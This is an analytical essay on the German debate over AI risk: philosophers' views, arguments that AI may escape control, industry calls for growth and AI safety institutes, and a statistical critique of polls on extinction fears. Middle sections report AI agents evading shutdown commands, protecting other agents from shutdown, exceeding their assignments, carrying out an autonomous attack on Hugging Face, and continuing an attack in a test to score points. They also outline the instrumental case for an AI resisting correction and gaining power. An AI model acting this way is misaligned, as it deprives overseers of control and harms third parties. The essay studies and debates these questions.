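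In a more careful version of the argument, a machine could escape human control only if it *wanted* something, and wanting requires a mind. The Deutscher Ethikrat's description of reinforcement learning suggests a reply. In this training method, an algorithm gets feedback on whether each step has brought it closer to a goal, and it can learn to accept short-term setbacks for a strategy that succeeds later. MuZero, a program from 2019, mastered chess, Go and shogi this way without anyone telling it the rules. It presumably does not want to win, but it still beats human opponents. If training left a system with a strategy that included disabling its own monitoring, people would have to deal with that strategy whether or not the system had a mind.

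In the best-known argument against machine minds, John Searle takes for granted the ability that makes machines dangerous. In his "Chinese Room", which the Council also discusses, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room and answers Chinese questions well by following instructions. Searle concluded that good answers do not prove understanding. But if someone outside asked how to make a nerve agent and the instructions covered it, the recipe would still work. Gabriel makes a similar concession when he allows that robots might one day, at most, be "zombies" whose behaviour hardly differs from ours, because a zombie general would be as dangerous as a conscious one.

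If Precht is right that nobody can put morality into code, a highly capable machine would have no conscience, which is close to what people who fear loss of control describe. His argument is reassuring only if machines without human understanding also stay weak.

The strongest version of this reassurance concerns ability. Planning for months, deceiving people or running a laboratory may require real judgement, and software may be incapable of it. In 2023 the Deutscher Ethikrat took the mistakes of language systems as a sign that they did not understand their own texts, and considered generally intelligent behaviour a long way off. This was a reasonable reading of a chatbot built on GPT-3, but it has not held up well. The length of task that AI agents can complete has since doubled repeatedly, as Bengio and colleagues found, and nobody had to settle the question of understanding first.

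So even if AI has no mind, it may still be dangerous, though it does not follow that it *will* escape control. The claim that AI has no mind is also useful to people who worry about control, because if Gabriel is right that we owe nothing to our machines, there is no moral objection to switching one off.

### A German tradition of expecting the worst

Three of the most influential German-language writers on technology in the twentieth century were preoccupied with the end of the world, so a national reluctance to think about it is an unlikely explanation for the German focus on responsibility.

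Günther Anders, who fled the Nazis and later settled in Vienna, published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man") in 1956. He argued that people can now make more than they can imagine. An engineer can help build a hydrogen bomb and feel nothing in particular, because nobody can picture, let alone mourn, a hundred million deaths. Anders called this the "Promethean gap" and thought it made people blind to the apocalypse they were preparing. His remedy was to train the imagination until it caught up. On this view, the fact that human extinction from AI sounds like science fiction is weak evidence about how likely it is.

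In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Imperative of Responsibility", 1979), Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could have vast consequences, the bad forecast should take priority over the good one. He reasoned that large technical projects can go wrong in more ways than they can go right, and that they gain momentum, which makes them very hard to correct after the early stages. His main reason was that nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity, even for a great prize, although a person may gamble with her own fortune.

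Applied to AI, Jonas's rule would put the burden of proof on developers. Critics would only have to show that the forecast of superintelligence killing everyone is serious, not that it will come true. The October 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe has much the same structure. The obvious objection is that Jonas set no clear threshold for which forecasts count as serious. Almost any technology could end badly in some scenario, and so could forgoing it, for example if AI would have found the drug that stops the next pandemic. Applying the rule requires a way to tell serious forecasts from idle ones, and AI experts disagree about which are which.

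Ulrich Beck, a Munich sociologist, asked how societies live with such dangers. *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society"), published in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, argues that the worst modern dangers are by-products of industry's success. People cannot see or smell them and rely on experts to know they exist. No insurer will cover them, and so many people contribute to them that no one is to blame, a condition Beck later called "organised irresponsibility". The Ethics Council's worry about blurred responsibility is similar. Beck turned to digital technology after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. Although he was a theorist of catastrophe, he too saw a data problem and wrote of a risk to freedom, but he died in 2015, before today's language models.

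The Federation of German Scientists did put AI in this line of dangers. The federation goes back to the nuclear physicists who warned in 1957 against arming West Germany with atomic weapons. In its *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles* (2018), a response to the AI principles that the Future of Life Institute had published the year before, it described AI as a new threat of "similar epochal magnitude" to nuclear technology and climate change. It considered the threat realistic only since the previous three years and barely known to the public. It feared that AI could undermine human control in general, including control over those older dangers. The federation thus compared AI to nuclear weapons five years before the extinction statement did. The paper's tone is closer to Anders than to risk analysis, with talk of Pandora's box and an "impotent human being", and it gives little explanation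 of how AI would become that powerful.

The Ethics Council asked for much less than Jonas would have. It acknowledged that people often cannot foresee the consequences of new technology, and concluded that anyone who assigns responsibility must take this uncertainty into account.

### Metzinger, the exception

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind in Mainz, took up superintelligence years before it became a public subject. In 2015 he co-wrote a discussion paper for the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015) covers automation, unemployment, superintelligence and artificial consciousness, and argues that risks on a large enough scale deserve to be taken very seriously even if they are improbable. This resembles Jonas's rule, but multiplying an enormous loss by its small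 probability means that a large enough benefit could still justify the risk, whereas Jonas would not allow it.

Two years later Metzinger (2017) described a superintelligence that cares about the welfare of all creatures that can feel and knows more about them than they do. It finds that bad experience almost always outweighs good in biological creatures, because suffering has an urgency that pleasure lacks, and concludes that it would be kinder if they did not exist. Metzinger meant this as a thought experiment, and one can reject how it weighs pleasure against suffering. But it raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by giving it good values, since people may not like what follows from the values they profess.

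Metzinger's best-known proposal, made in 2021, is a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that no theory can reliably identify which systems can suffer, and that because software can be copied, one mistake could produce suffering on an enormous scale. Such beings could not consent and would have no one to represent them. Gabriel's argument of the same year would make the moratorium pointless, but if he is wrong, treating machines as unable to suffer could be a terrible mistake. The moratorium would do little to prevent human extinction, because a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything.

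Metzinger also tried to influence policy. He sat on the expert group that drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission and helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In April 2019 he complained in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives had resisted and that the final text referred only to "critical concerns". He wrote that it also neglected long-term risks, and he called the exercise "ethics washing". A year later, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission's white paper on AI in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* and asked whether the ethicists in the group had been a fig leaf.

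This is one participant's account, and the industry members would probably tell it differently. The list included both state scoring, a present harm, and uncontrollable AI, and Metzinger evidently saw no need to choose between them. The EU banned social scoring in the AI Act but left military AI out of the law.

### Who has changed position

By 2026 German intellectuals were discussing AI in front of paying audiences. In June the Cologne philosophy festival phil.COLOGNE (2026) held a "long night" of artificial intelligence, with an accompanying list of books on comfort, work, ethics, fascism and language machines. No title on the list mentions extinction or loss of control, though a festival programme is thin evidence. Rainer Mühlhoff wrote the book on fascism and also took it on a lecture tour. *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)* announces his talks, including one about algorithms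 taking power. He sees the danger as coming from the politics of the people who build and use AI.

Gabriel has changed his position most clearly. At a Munich technology conference, Gabriel (2024) still doubted in *The New Ethics of AI* that AI is intelligent in the way people are, but he took a step towards his later view by proposing a system to study and improve human moral thinking. In the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 26 January 2026, Gabriel (2026) wrote that AI systems see through human feelings more deeply than we do ourselves and know us better than all psychotherapists combined. He compared philosophers who keep naming limits that AI will supposedly never cross to people muttering desperate incantations. He did not mention in the article that he used to name such limits himself.

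Gabriel has changed his mind more about what AI can do than about whether it is conscious. He puts words like "know" in quotation marks when they refer to machines, and writes that AI takes no part in the bodily side of human relationships but can simulate the mirroring of emotions. *Does the world even exist?* (Lüber, 2026), a profile for the website deutschland.de, reports that he now considers AI capable of emotional intelligence and wants an "ethics with AI" instead of an ethics of AI. This is still a large concession for someone who made the beach comparison, because he now accepts that a system can understand people well enough to influence them, in whatever sense of "understand" matters for the result.

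His new position does not fit neatly into any of the German camps. Gabriel calls data protection violations, disinformation and election manipulation real political dangers, but says the more fundamental problem is that we are no longer alone in our own inner lives. He also wants Europe to fund companies that turn ethics into a competitive advantage, which the opportunity-first camp would welcome. He gets the dates wrong when he calls it ironic that the EU passed the AI Act shortly before the breakthrough of language models. The Commission proposed the law in 2021, but the EU adopted it in 2024, well after ChatGPT's release, with added rules for general-purpose models.

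Gabriel does not mention extinction in the article, but he writes that nothing and nobody can stop the development of AI any more. He still sees a purpose in regulation, but thinks people will have to learn to live with AI and shape it. Jonas saw the same kind of momentum in technology and took it as a reason to intervene before it was too late.

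## Two opposing cases: AI may escape control, and fear of AI costs Germany growth

Germans who worry most about losing control of AI share Jonas's wish to act early, but they base their case mainly on how developers train and test it. Germany's digital industry also believes that time is running out, but it fears that Germany will be too late to build the technology.

### Why a machine might resist correction

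The novelist Karl von Wendt has given one of the clearest German statements of the case that AI may escape control. He wrote a doctoral thesis on AI in 1988, founded several start-ups and publishes fiction about AI risks under the name Karl Olsberg. In March 2024, Heil and von Wendt went through the argument in an interview for a journal of technology assessment, the study of new technology's consequences.

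According to von Wendt, we might be unable to correct an AI because it is more intelligent than we are or has spread through our computer networks like a virus.

Von Wendt starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. When someone has a house built, for example, the client may explain the job badly, the builder may want to do as little as possible for the money, and defects may take years to show. He thinks the problem is worse with AI, because we understand AI far less well than we understand people, and nobody can sue it for damages.

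The next step in the argument concerns AI systems that pursue a goal and can include themselves in their plans. Such a system cannot reach its goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody programmed it with a will to survive. Gaining influence and stopping people from changing its goal would also help with almost any goal. So would more computing power, and von Wendt imagines a system that covers the world with server farms and heats the planet. Its developers could rule that out in advance if they thought of it, but he points out that nobody knew to watch carbon dioxide when industrialisation began.

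An AI system might escape human control if it were good at long-term planning and manipulation, even if it couldn't do simple everyday tasks.

This argument shows that resistance would be useful to a machine with a fixed goal, but not that training produces machines that pursue goals so single-mindedly. Von Wendt conceded in 2024 that GPT-4 and its rivals did not make and follow long-term plans, and said his case rested on theory rather than the technology of the time.

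### Evidence from Stuttgart and Tübingen

By 2026 German researchers could cite the behaviour of AI systems when discussing whether AI may escape control. In September the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with expert comment, asked nine researchers about a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for slower AI development. One of Amodei's reasons was an attack by autonomous AI on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) contains the researchers' answers.

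Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety research group in Stuttgart, said that AI agents in experiments already evade commands to shut down, protect other agents from shutdown and pursue goals beyond their assignments. He considered the Hugging Face incident typical of this behavior. In his view, the damage stays small while such systems have little reach, but grows as people give them more access.

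Hagendorff thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely. He expects a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time, until they lack the time and the technical means to take it back. He also rejects the estimate that AI has a ten percent chance of wiping out humanity, because no method or data supports that figure. This is a problem for Mannino and colleagues, who took improbable risks seriously if enough was at stake, because their reasoning needs a probability to multiply by the stakes. The objection is weaker against Jonas's rule, which requires only that the bad forecast be serious.

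Jonas Geiping, who works on AI safety in Tübingen, offered an explanation for the behaviour at a press briefing in August, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). He said that over the past two years developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving many test problems. The resulting models are excellent at solving problems but sometimes give more weight to the solution than to what is allowed. Geiping described a British test in which a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, noticed that its surroundings looked like the real internet, and continued its attack because it could score points.

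Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, spoke against both alarmism and euphoria at the same briefing. He said that talk of models "breaking out" suggests they know they are locked in, and that in many of these cases the testers had greatly reduced the safeguards. He also reminded the journalists that AI companies hoping to go public have money at stake. His point about safeguards is the strongest, because such tests show what models do when little restricts them but provide little evidence of how often they would do it in ordinary use. The point is less reassuring in the case of Hugging Face, an outside platform that had not agreed to take part in any test.

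Anne Lauscher, who researches trustworthy AI in Hamburg, added that a few years ago nobody could imagine giving a language model internet access and thousands of tools. She did not accept that newer models are generally harder to secure, and said the higher risk comes from the combination of a model's abilities, its tools and how it is used. She said a model is only safe at a particular moment, because attack methods keep developing.

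### What the advocates of control want

Von Wendt wants development of general AI to stop until people know how to control it, and the money to go into specialised systems instead. His favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and has greatly helped medical research. He believes such systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems without risking humanity's future. That is optimistic, and he admits that companies find general systems attractive because one model can do nearly everything. He supports a moratorium because it would slow what he calls a race across a minefield.

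Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, signed the pause letter for a more modest reason. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said researchers should use the break to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks.

The campaigners go further. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), entered in the Bundestag's lobby register in January 2026, calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law, on the same two conditions as the appeal of October 2025. An authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs, and independent testers would examine systems before release. The Social Democratic politician Matthias David Mieves supports a second campaign, by ControlAI. It evidently came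 from abroad, because its *Campaign Statement* mentions protecting Germans and then calls on Canada to negotiate the ban.

Others point first to Germany's lack of expertise in AI safety. Writing for the think tank KIRA in March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that only Germany and Italy were missing from the international network of AI safety institutes. Hagendorff says that Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense, so hardly anyone there is learning to test models independently.

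Von Wendt complained that Germany hardly took existential risk from AI seriously. Reinhard Heil, who interviewed him, objected that German institutions had studied AI risks at length, but agreed that uncontrollable AI got less attention. The federal research ministry later funded a project on uncontrollable AI in Karlsruhe, in 2024 and 2025. ITAS's project page, *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, justifies the work partly by its importance for the economic success of AI. The researchers' publications examine the unstated assumptions behind existential AI risk, and one is titled with a question about whether people are "hyping up" AI beyond human controllability.

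### What caution is supposed to cost

The industry's case now goes beyond complaints about paperwork. Bitkom makes the fullest version of it in *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (July 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that equals or surpasses people in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Bitkom considers it plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It cites, among other evidence, measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of programming tasks AI can complete alone has doubled about every three months since 2024, faster than the long-run trend.

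Bitkom expects AGI, if it arrives, to bring unprecedented growth and shift military power. States that control the technology could permanently dominate the others. Unless Germany could develop and run AI itself, it would then have to live with American or Chinese answers to its own social questions.

The dependence is already real. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company switched both off at short notice. A German firm that had built its software on either model could have done nothing about it, however carefully it had followed European law. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a May letter in the Bundestag's lobby register, points to a related weakness, noting that an earlier Mythos model carried out multi-stage attacks on company networks on its own in British tests.

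Bitkom wants faster permits for data centres, better conditions for venture capital, more public money and looser data protection. German AI start-ups received 13.2 billion euros between 2013 and 2024, or 2.8 percent of the American total. The American economy is only about six times the size of Germany's, which explains a small part of the difference. Bitkom calculates that the federal government plans to spend little more than one billion euros of its 555-billion-euro budget for 2027 on civilian AI. In August, Bitkom (2026) gave the government's AI roadmap a mixed review and asked for more money in view of possible AGI.

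It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from caution. In a survey Bitkom cites, 69 percent of companies said data protection rules made it harder to train models on enough good data. But when Bitkom asked companies what kept them from *using* AI, 53 percent named legal uncertainty, 53 percent a lack of technical knowledge, and 51 percent a lack of staff, followed by data protection requirements at 48 percent. These are the companies' own explanations, and clearer rules might help a company that is unsure what the law requires as much as fewer rules would.

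Bitkom's July paper cites economists mainly on how large the change could be. It quotes a statement by 200 researchers and industry figures, 16 of them Nobel laureates in economics, who believe that within ten years AI could change the economy more than the industrial revolution did. The statement supports the claim that a great deal is at stake, but it is not evidence that the GDPR or the AI Act is what holds Germany back.

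### The campaign against the AI Act's timetable

Business leaders and politicians directed most of their criticism at the AI Act in 2025. In July the heads of Siemens and SAP, Roland Busch and Christian Klein, called in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* for a fundamental revision of Europe's AI rules. They wanted Europe to reform its data rules before spending heavily on data centres, so even advocates of growth disagree about what to do first. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, Germany and France asked for a twelve-month delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The next day the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months.

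High-risk uses include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The AI Act deals with loss of control separately, through its duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Delaying the high-risk rules therefore hurts people who put data protection and work first more than it hurts those who fear runaway AI. The two sides clashed directly in 2023, when Germany wanted to keep foundation models, the large models on which other applications are built, out of the law's binding rules. Von Wendt was relieved when that attempt apparently failed, though he doubted that the rules would achieve much while nobody understood how the models reach their decisions.

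### "German Angst"

People who think Germany is too cautious often call the problem "German Angst", a phrase Germans also use in English for a supposed national habit of expecting the worst from anything new and hesitating until others have moved ahead. Critics have applied it to nuclear power and genetic engineering, and now to AI.

The data give little support to the claim that fear of AI is costing Germany growth. Company use of AI has nearly tripled, which is hard to reconcile with a paralysing fear, although according to Bitkom nine in ten companies still see themselves at the beginning. Among the public, Bitkom found in April 2026 that 22 percent neither used AI nor could imagine doing so. The share was 37 percent among people aged 65 and over and 13 percent among those under 30, so the reluctance has at least as much to do with age as with nationality. Only a comparison with other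 countries can show whether Germans are *unusually* afraid. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, Germans were less worried about AI than Americans and Italians, who were among the most worried.

The phrase also attributes a worry to the character of the people who have it, without addressing whether the worry is justified. Von Wendt objected to a similar habit in the debate over extinction warnings. He understood why people distrust Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but wanted to discuss arguments instead of motives.

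### How Bitkom changed its position

In October 2020 Bitkom published a survey in which one in five Germans believed that machines would take over the world at some point. Its then president, Achim Berg, blamed science fiction. He said that there was no danger of AI seizing power outside Hollywood films, and that algorithms were good at specialised tasks such as planning routes and recognising images. Bitkom proposed education as the remedy and announced a series of fact sheets on topics such as detecting epilepsy and caring for lawns.

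Berg's description fitted the AI that most people used in 2020. But the survey had asked what machines would do *at some point*, and his answer described what they could do at the time.

In June 2026 Bitkom itself asked the state to set up a German institute, modelled on Britain's, to test the most capable AI models and research ways of keeping them controllable. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) lists loss of control as a danger alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation. It proposes funding of at least 100 million euros for the first two years and 75 million a year after that, tied to the institute's success in hiring leading experts. Bitkom (2026) reported that the National Security Council decided on 9 June to set up such an institute.

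Bitkom's change of position was complete by November. IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reported that Berg's successor, Ralf Wintergerst, called Bitkom's own finding on the fear of extinction "a call to action". He said that "theoretical alarmism" and numerous security incidents had destroyed trust and shown what uncontrolled AI could now do. Alarmism cannot have shown that, though the incidents may have, so his statement reads like a compromise between Bitkom's old position and its new one. *Not-Aus für KI*, published by manage it, reported that Wintergerst also praised the government for founding the institute and said the risks of powerful AI do not stop at national borders.

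Bitkom's reasons were probably mixed. Its papers point to new abilities, above all an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in common operating systems and browsers in April 2026. Bitkom's members also gain if the public believes that somebody is checking AI, because distrust is bad for sales. The institute Bitkom wants would place little burden on them, since it would have no power to regulate and would rely on companies to let it test unreleased models voluntarily. It would cover loss of control, although Bitkom once said that fears of machine rule belonged in the cinema. Bitkom would keep it away from data protection, labour, consumer protection and AI ethics because other bodies deal with those, though they include most of the subjects for which the German debate is known.

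### Where the two cases agree and where they collide

Both sides now expect AI to improve quickly and think public money should be spent on the risk of losing control of it. They also agree that Germany lacks people who understand the most capable models. Hagendorff points to a lack of professorships, while Bitkom compares the federal government unfavourably with Britain, whose security institute alone employs over 250 people. Bitkom even uses a KIRA study to argue for more data centres. Hoos, who signed the pause letter, could therefore support both a pause and European investment in AI in the same interview without contradicting himself. The same laboratories might develop von Wendt's specialised systems and the industrial and medical AI that Bitkom wants to promote.

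The two sides disagree about whether a strong domestic AI industry offers protection. Bitkom believes that only a country with its own capabilities can use AI according to its own values. Fersen (2026) replied to a military version of this idea in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, on a blog named after the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler. He argued that a state that builds a super-AI as protection against an enemy's must be able to control its own, and that being ahead of the enemy does not prove it can. This is a good objection to a race to superintelligence, but a weaker one to building data centres so that German hospitals do not depend on a decision in Washington.

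They also disagree about speed. PauseAI Germany wants an authority that can refuse permission for a training run, whereas Bitkom wants data centres built as fast as possible and fears that Europe is running out of time to shape the technology. Hagendorff noted that Amodei, who holds both aims, makes a slowdown conditional on America extending its lead over China, and replied that an arms race and a coordinated slowdown do not go together.

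PauseAI Germany and Bitkom disagree most sharply about what should happen when a model fails a test. PauseAI Germany's plan would bar the developer from releasing the model, while Bitkom's institute would send a report to the ministries. Bitkom could fairly argue that enforcing the rules for general-purpose models is the EU's job. But neither of its two position papers sets out what the German government should do if the institute concluded that nobody could control a model German companies were already using.

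## What Germans say they fear from AI

In Bitkom's November 2026 poll, 49 percent of respondents feared that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Bitkom's research company questioned 1,006 people in Germany aged 16 and over. IT Finanzmagazin reported a wide gap between the generations, with 34 percent of people aged 16 to 29 sharing this fear, compared with 61 percent of those aged 65 and over.

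Two earlier polls asked Germans about comparable scenarios, with very different results.

| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, October 2020 | 1,004 people aged 16 and over, by telephone | Agreement that machines will take over the world at some point | 20% agreed |
| KIRA, April 2023 (summary by bidt) | 2,500 people aged 18 and over | The most worrying effects of AI | 58.4% named a super-AI that threatens humanity |
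| Bitkom, November 2026 | 1,006 people aged 16 and over | Fear that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% had this fear |

### Why the three polls are not a trend

The polls asked three different questions, which would have produced different numbers even if asked on the same day. The results therefore don't reliably show a trend, although in date order they suggest that fear nearly tripled in under three years and then eased a little.

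In a 2020 Bitkom survey, 20 percent of respondents agreed that machines *will* take over the world at some point. Six years later, 49 percent said they feared that AI *could* wipe out humanity. The share could have risen this much without anyone changing their mind, because someone who put the chance at one in four would have had to disagree with the first statement but could truthfully have agreed with the second. The outcomes differ too, since machines that ruled the world might keep people alive, and a few respondents may have expected the takeover without minding it much.

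KIRA asked what worried people *most*, and the answer depends on both how likely they think something is and how bad it would be. Many parents, for example, would rank the death of a child first, though they consider it very unlikely. A high rank for the super-AI therefore shows that people find the prospect terrible, but they may not expect it to happen.

The 2020 poll also shows how much wording matters. In the same interviews, 46 percent feared that machines would *entmündigen* human beings, a term from the old German guardianship law, under which a court could take away an adult's right to make decisions. That is more than twice the 20 percent who believed that machines would rule the world, although the two ideas are similar. Fear appears almost unchanged if the 49 percent of 2026 is compared with the 46 percent, more than doubled if it is compared with the 20 percent, and lower if it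 is compared with KIRA's 58 percent.

The fear may really have grown. AI models became far more capable between 2020 and 2026. Bitkom also published its latest figures two months after a researcher left Anthropic and said developers there believed the technology could destroy humanity, as *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* reported. The simplest check would be for Bitkom to read people the 2020 statement again, word for word.

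### How precise the figures are

A poll of 1,006 people can miss the true share in the population by chance alone. For a random sample, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of respondents. With p = 0.49 and n = 1,006, it is 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters usually give a margin of 1.96 standard errors, because about 95 out of 100 random samples land within that distance of the true value. Here the margin is 3.1 points, so the true share probably lies between 46 and 52 percent. It is fair to say that about half fear extinction, but the poll can't show whether they are a majority or a minority.

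The figures for age groups are less precise because each group has fewer respondents. Roughly a sixth of the population over 16 is younger than 30, and somewhat more than a quarter is 65 or older. If Bitkom's sample had the same age distribution, it contained about 170 young and 270 old respondents, with margins of error of about 7 and 6 points. The 27-point gap between the two groups is much too large to be due to sampling error.

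KIRA's ranking is less certain at the top. The super-AI came first with 58.4 percent, ahead of AI's influence on public discourse with 56.7 percent and surveillance with 54.0 percent. With 2,500 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between two answers in the same poll is between 2 and 3 points, depending on how many people chose both. The super-AI's lead over public discourse is smaller than this margin, so their order could easily be reversed in another sample. Its 4.4-point lead over surveillance is probably real.

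These margins of error cover only the chance differences between random samples. They don't account for people who refuse to talk to pollsters, who may be more distrustful than those who agree. Pollsters correct for part of this problem by weighting: if too few young men answer, each one who does counts for more. In its spring 2026 survey, for example, Bitkom called both landlines and mobile phones and adjusted the results to the Microcensus, a large official household survey. But the Microcensus has no figures on how anxious people are, so pollsters can't weight for that.

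Whether people respond online or by telephone can also affect their answers, which is another reason to be careful when comparing percentages from different organisations. For acatech's *Was die Deutschen über Technik denken* (2025), the polling company Forsa surveyed 2,003 randomly selected German speakers online. People alone at a screen may admit to fears they would feel foolish mentioning on the telephone, or may just answer faster.

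### What happens when a pollster names the danger

All three polls on takeover and extinction used prompted questions, and survey researchers have known for decades that such questions strongly affect answers. In an experiment published in 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing their country. In the group that answered in its own words, only about 2 percent mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, abortion or pollution. In another group, which heard these four subjects read out but could still name something else, 60 percent picked one of the four.

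The share of Germans who would mention extinction if asked what bothers them about AI is very likely lower than the 49 percent, perhaps much lower. Its size is unknown because none of the three polls included an open question. Answers to open questions can also mislead, because people tend to mention whatever was recently in the news and may not think of something they sincerely fear during a phone interview.

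KIRA's poll is the most informative on this point because it prompted respondents with every danger in its ranking. If prompting alone explained the answers, one would expect fewer people to say they fear a science-fiction super-AI than surveillance, which most of them have at least read about, but more did. KIRA's own interest in the subject and the timing of its interviews are reasons for caution. Neither would account for the whole 58 percent, but either could have moved the super-AI up a place or two in the ranking.

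Fear of extinction also coexists with considerable optimism. In Bitkom's November poll, 49 percent feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and 56 percent considered it more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity. At least 5 percent must therefore have given both answers, and the real overlap is probably larger. Among people aged 65 and over, the shares were 61 and 49 percent, so at least 10 percent gave both answers.

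These respondents may think extinction is possible but unlikely and otherwise expect great benefits, a consistent position that quite a few AI researchers hold. Or they may simply have agreed with a frightening statement and then with a hopeful one. Bitkom could distinguish between these explanations by asking people how likely they think extinction is, or whether the worry has ever affected anything they do.

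In polls, about half of Germans say they have this fear when asked about it directly, and when they can choose among several dangers, they rank it as high as the familiar ones. There is no evidence for a stronger claim, such as that half the country regularly worries about it.

### The fears on Bitkom's list

Bitkom telephoned 1,003 people between mid-February and mid-March 2026 and asked what worried them about AI, allowing several answers. According to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), half worried about false information that is hard to recognise, and half worried that there were too few rules and controls. Another worry, shared by 49 percent, was that AI would get too much power.

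Worries about personal data came fourth at 43 percent, followed by AI being opaque (42 percent) and giving wrong results (41 percent). Fewer people worried that AI would manipulate them (27 percent), make them stupid (24 percent) or discriminate against people (18 percent). Eleven percent had no worries.

These respondents also chose their answers from a list. The shares add up to almost 350 percent, so the average respondent chose about three and a half worries, more than most people would name unaided. Extinction was not on the list. Anyone who feared it would presumably have chosen "too much power", but so would someone who thinks a handful of American companies have too much influence, or who objects to a computer deciding on a loan. The 49 percent in the spring and the 49 percent in November are therefore not necessarily the same people with the same fear.

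Unlike the polls on extinction, Bitkom's list allows a comparison over time, because Bitkom had asked about most of the items a year earlier. In 2025 more Germans worried about their data (49 percent) than about AI's power (44 percent), but by spring 2026 the order had reversed. Complaints about opacity fell from 51 to 42 percent and fear of manipulation from 34 to 27. With about a thousand respondents in each survey, a change must exceed roughly 4 points to rule out chance, and the shifts in worry about data and power only just exceed that.

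Four in ten Germans worry about their data when it comes to AI, but that worry was declining while unease about AI's power was growing. This suggests that Germans don't think about AI mainly as a data protection problem. Bitkom finished its interviews before the most alarming news of 2026, about Mythos and Hugging Face, so both trends had begun before then.

In the same survey, 72 percent agreed that Germany depends too much on the United States for AI, a larger share than chose any worry on the list. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50 percent for disinformation, because people agree with a single statement more readily than they pick an item from a long list. Still, the public evidently shares this concern with the opportunity-first camp.

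### Fear of the people who use it

Germans seem to fear what people will do with AI more than what AI will do by itself. In the November poll, 80 percent saw AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, compared with the 49 percent who feared an AI acting on its own. *Umfrage* reported that a large majority in the September Forsa poll were concerned about the effects of AI misuse on democracy.

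Part of the difference comes from the wording. The phrase "in the wrong hands" encourages agreement, because even ordinary tools can be dangerous in the wrong hands. The statement is also a weaker claim than extinction, since something can endanger humanity without killing everyone. Even so, a gap of 31 points within one poll is large, and it fits Bitkom's 2020 findings, in which 47 percent worried that companies might misuse AI and 34 percent that the state might, while only 20 percent believed that machines would take over.

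People who fear misuse do not clearly belong to any of the German camps. They may be thinking of an AI-designed pandemic or of a company that spies on its staff, and the poll does not distinguish between the two.

The 2026 poll also asked how people personally felt about AI systems that plan, decide and act on their own, often sold as agents. 47 percent were confident and 49 percent worried. The split was the same on the extinction question, although the question about agents did not mention deaths. This suggests that many of the 49 percent who feared extinction were expressing a general unease about machines that act by themselves. Confirming this would require the individual answers, because the two groups of 49 percent may consist of different people.

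### Work

At work, the concerns of ordinary employees are close to those of the experts on data protection and ethics. In spring 2026, Bitkom asked 550 working people about the biggest drawbacks of AI at their own workplace. The most common answer was that nobody knows who is responsible when AI makes a mistake (62 percent), followed by not knowing where the data goes (59 percent) and having less contact with other people (55 percent).

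The first of these is nearly word for word the problem that concerned the German Ethics Council, and data protection officers raised the second with OpenAI in 2023. On this evidence, the German elite debate does address what people care about when the subject is AI at work.

Fear for one's own job was much less common. 22 percent named it as a drawback, and 23 percent thought AI could largely replace them in their occupation, while 29 percent thought it could replace their boss. Yet 22 percent said their employer had already cut jobs or left them unfilled because of AI. These reports are second-hand, as few employees know why a colleague's post stayed empty, but they make it less likely that people are calm about job losses simply because they are unaware of them.

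In Bitkom's 2020 poll, more people worried about monitoring than about job losses. In 2026, 19 percent felt that AI was monitoring them and 22 percent feared for their job, a difference too small to be meaningful with 550 respondents. The newer question was also narrower, covering respondents' own workplaces rather than society at large. People are often less worried about their own job than about other people's, so these results do not contradict the unions' forecasts of upheaval in the labour market.

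### Did optimism collapse in 2026?

According to Bitkom's 2026 press releases, 69 percent of Germans saw AI as an opportunity in April and 56 percent did in November, a fall of 13 points. Sampling error cannot explain the fall, because the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points.

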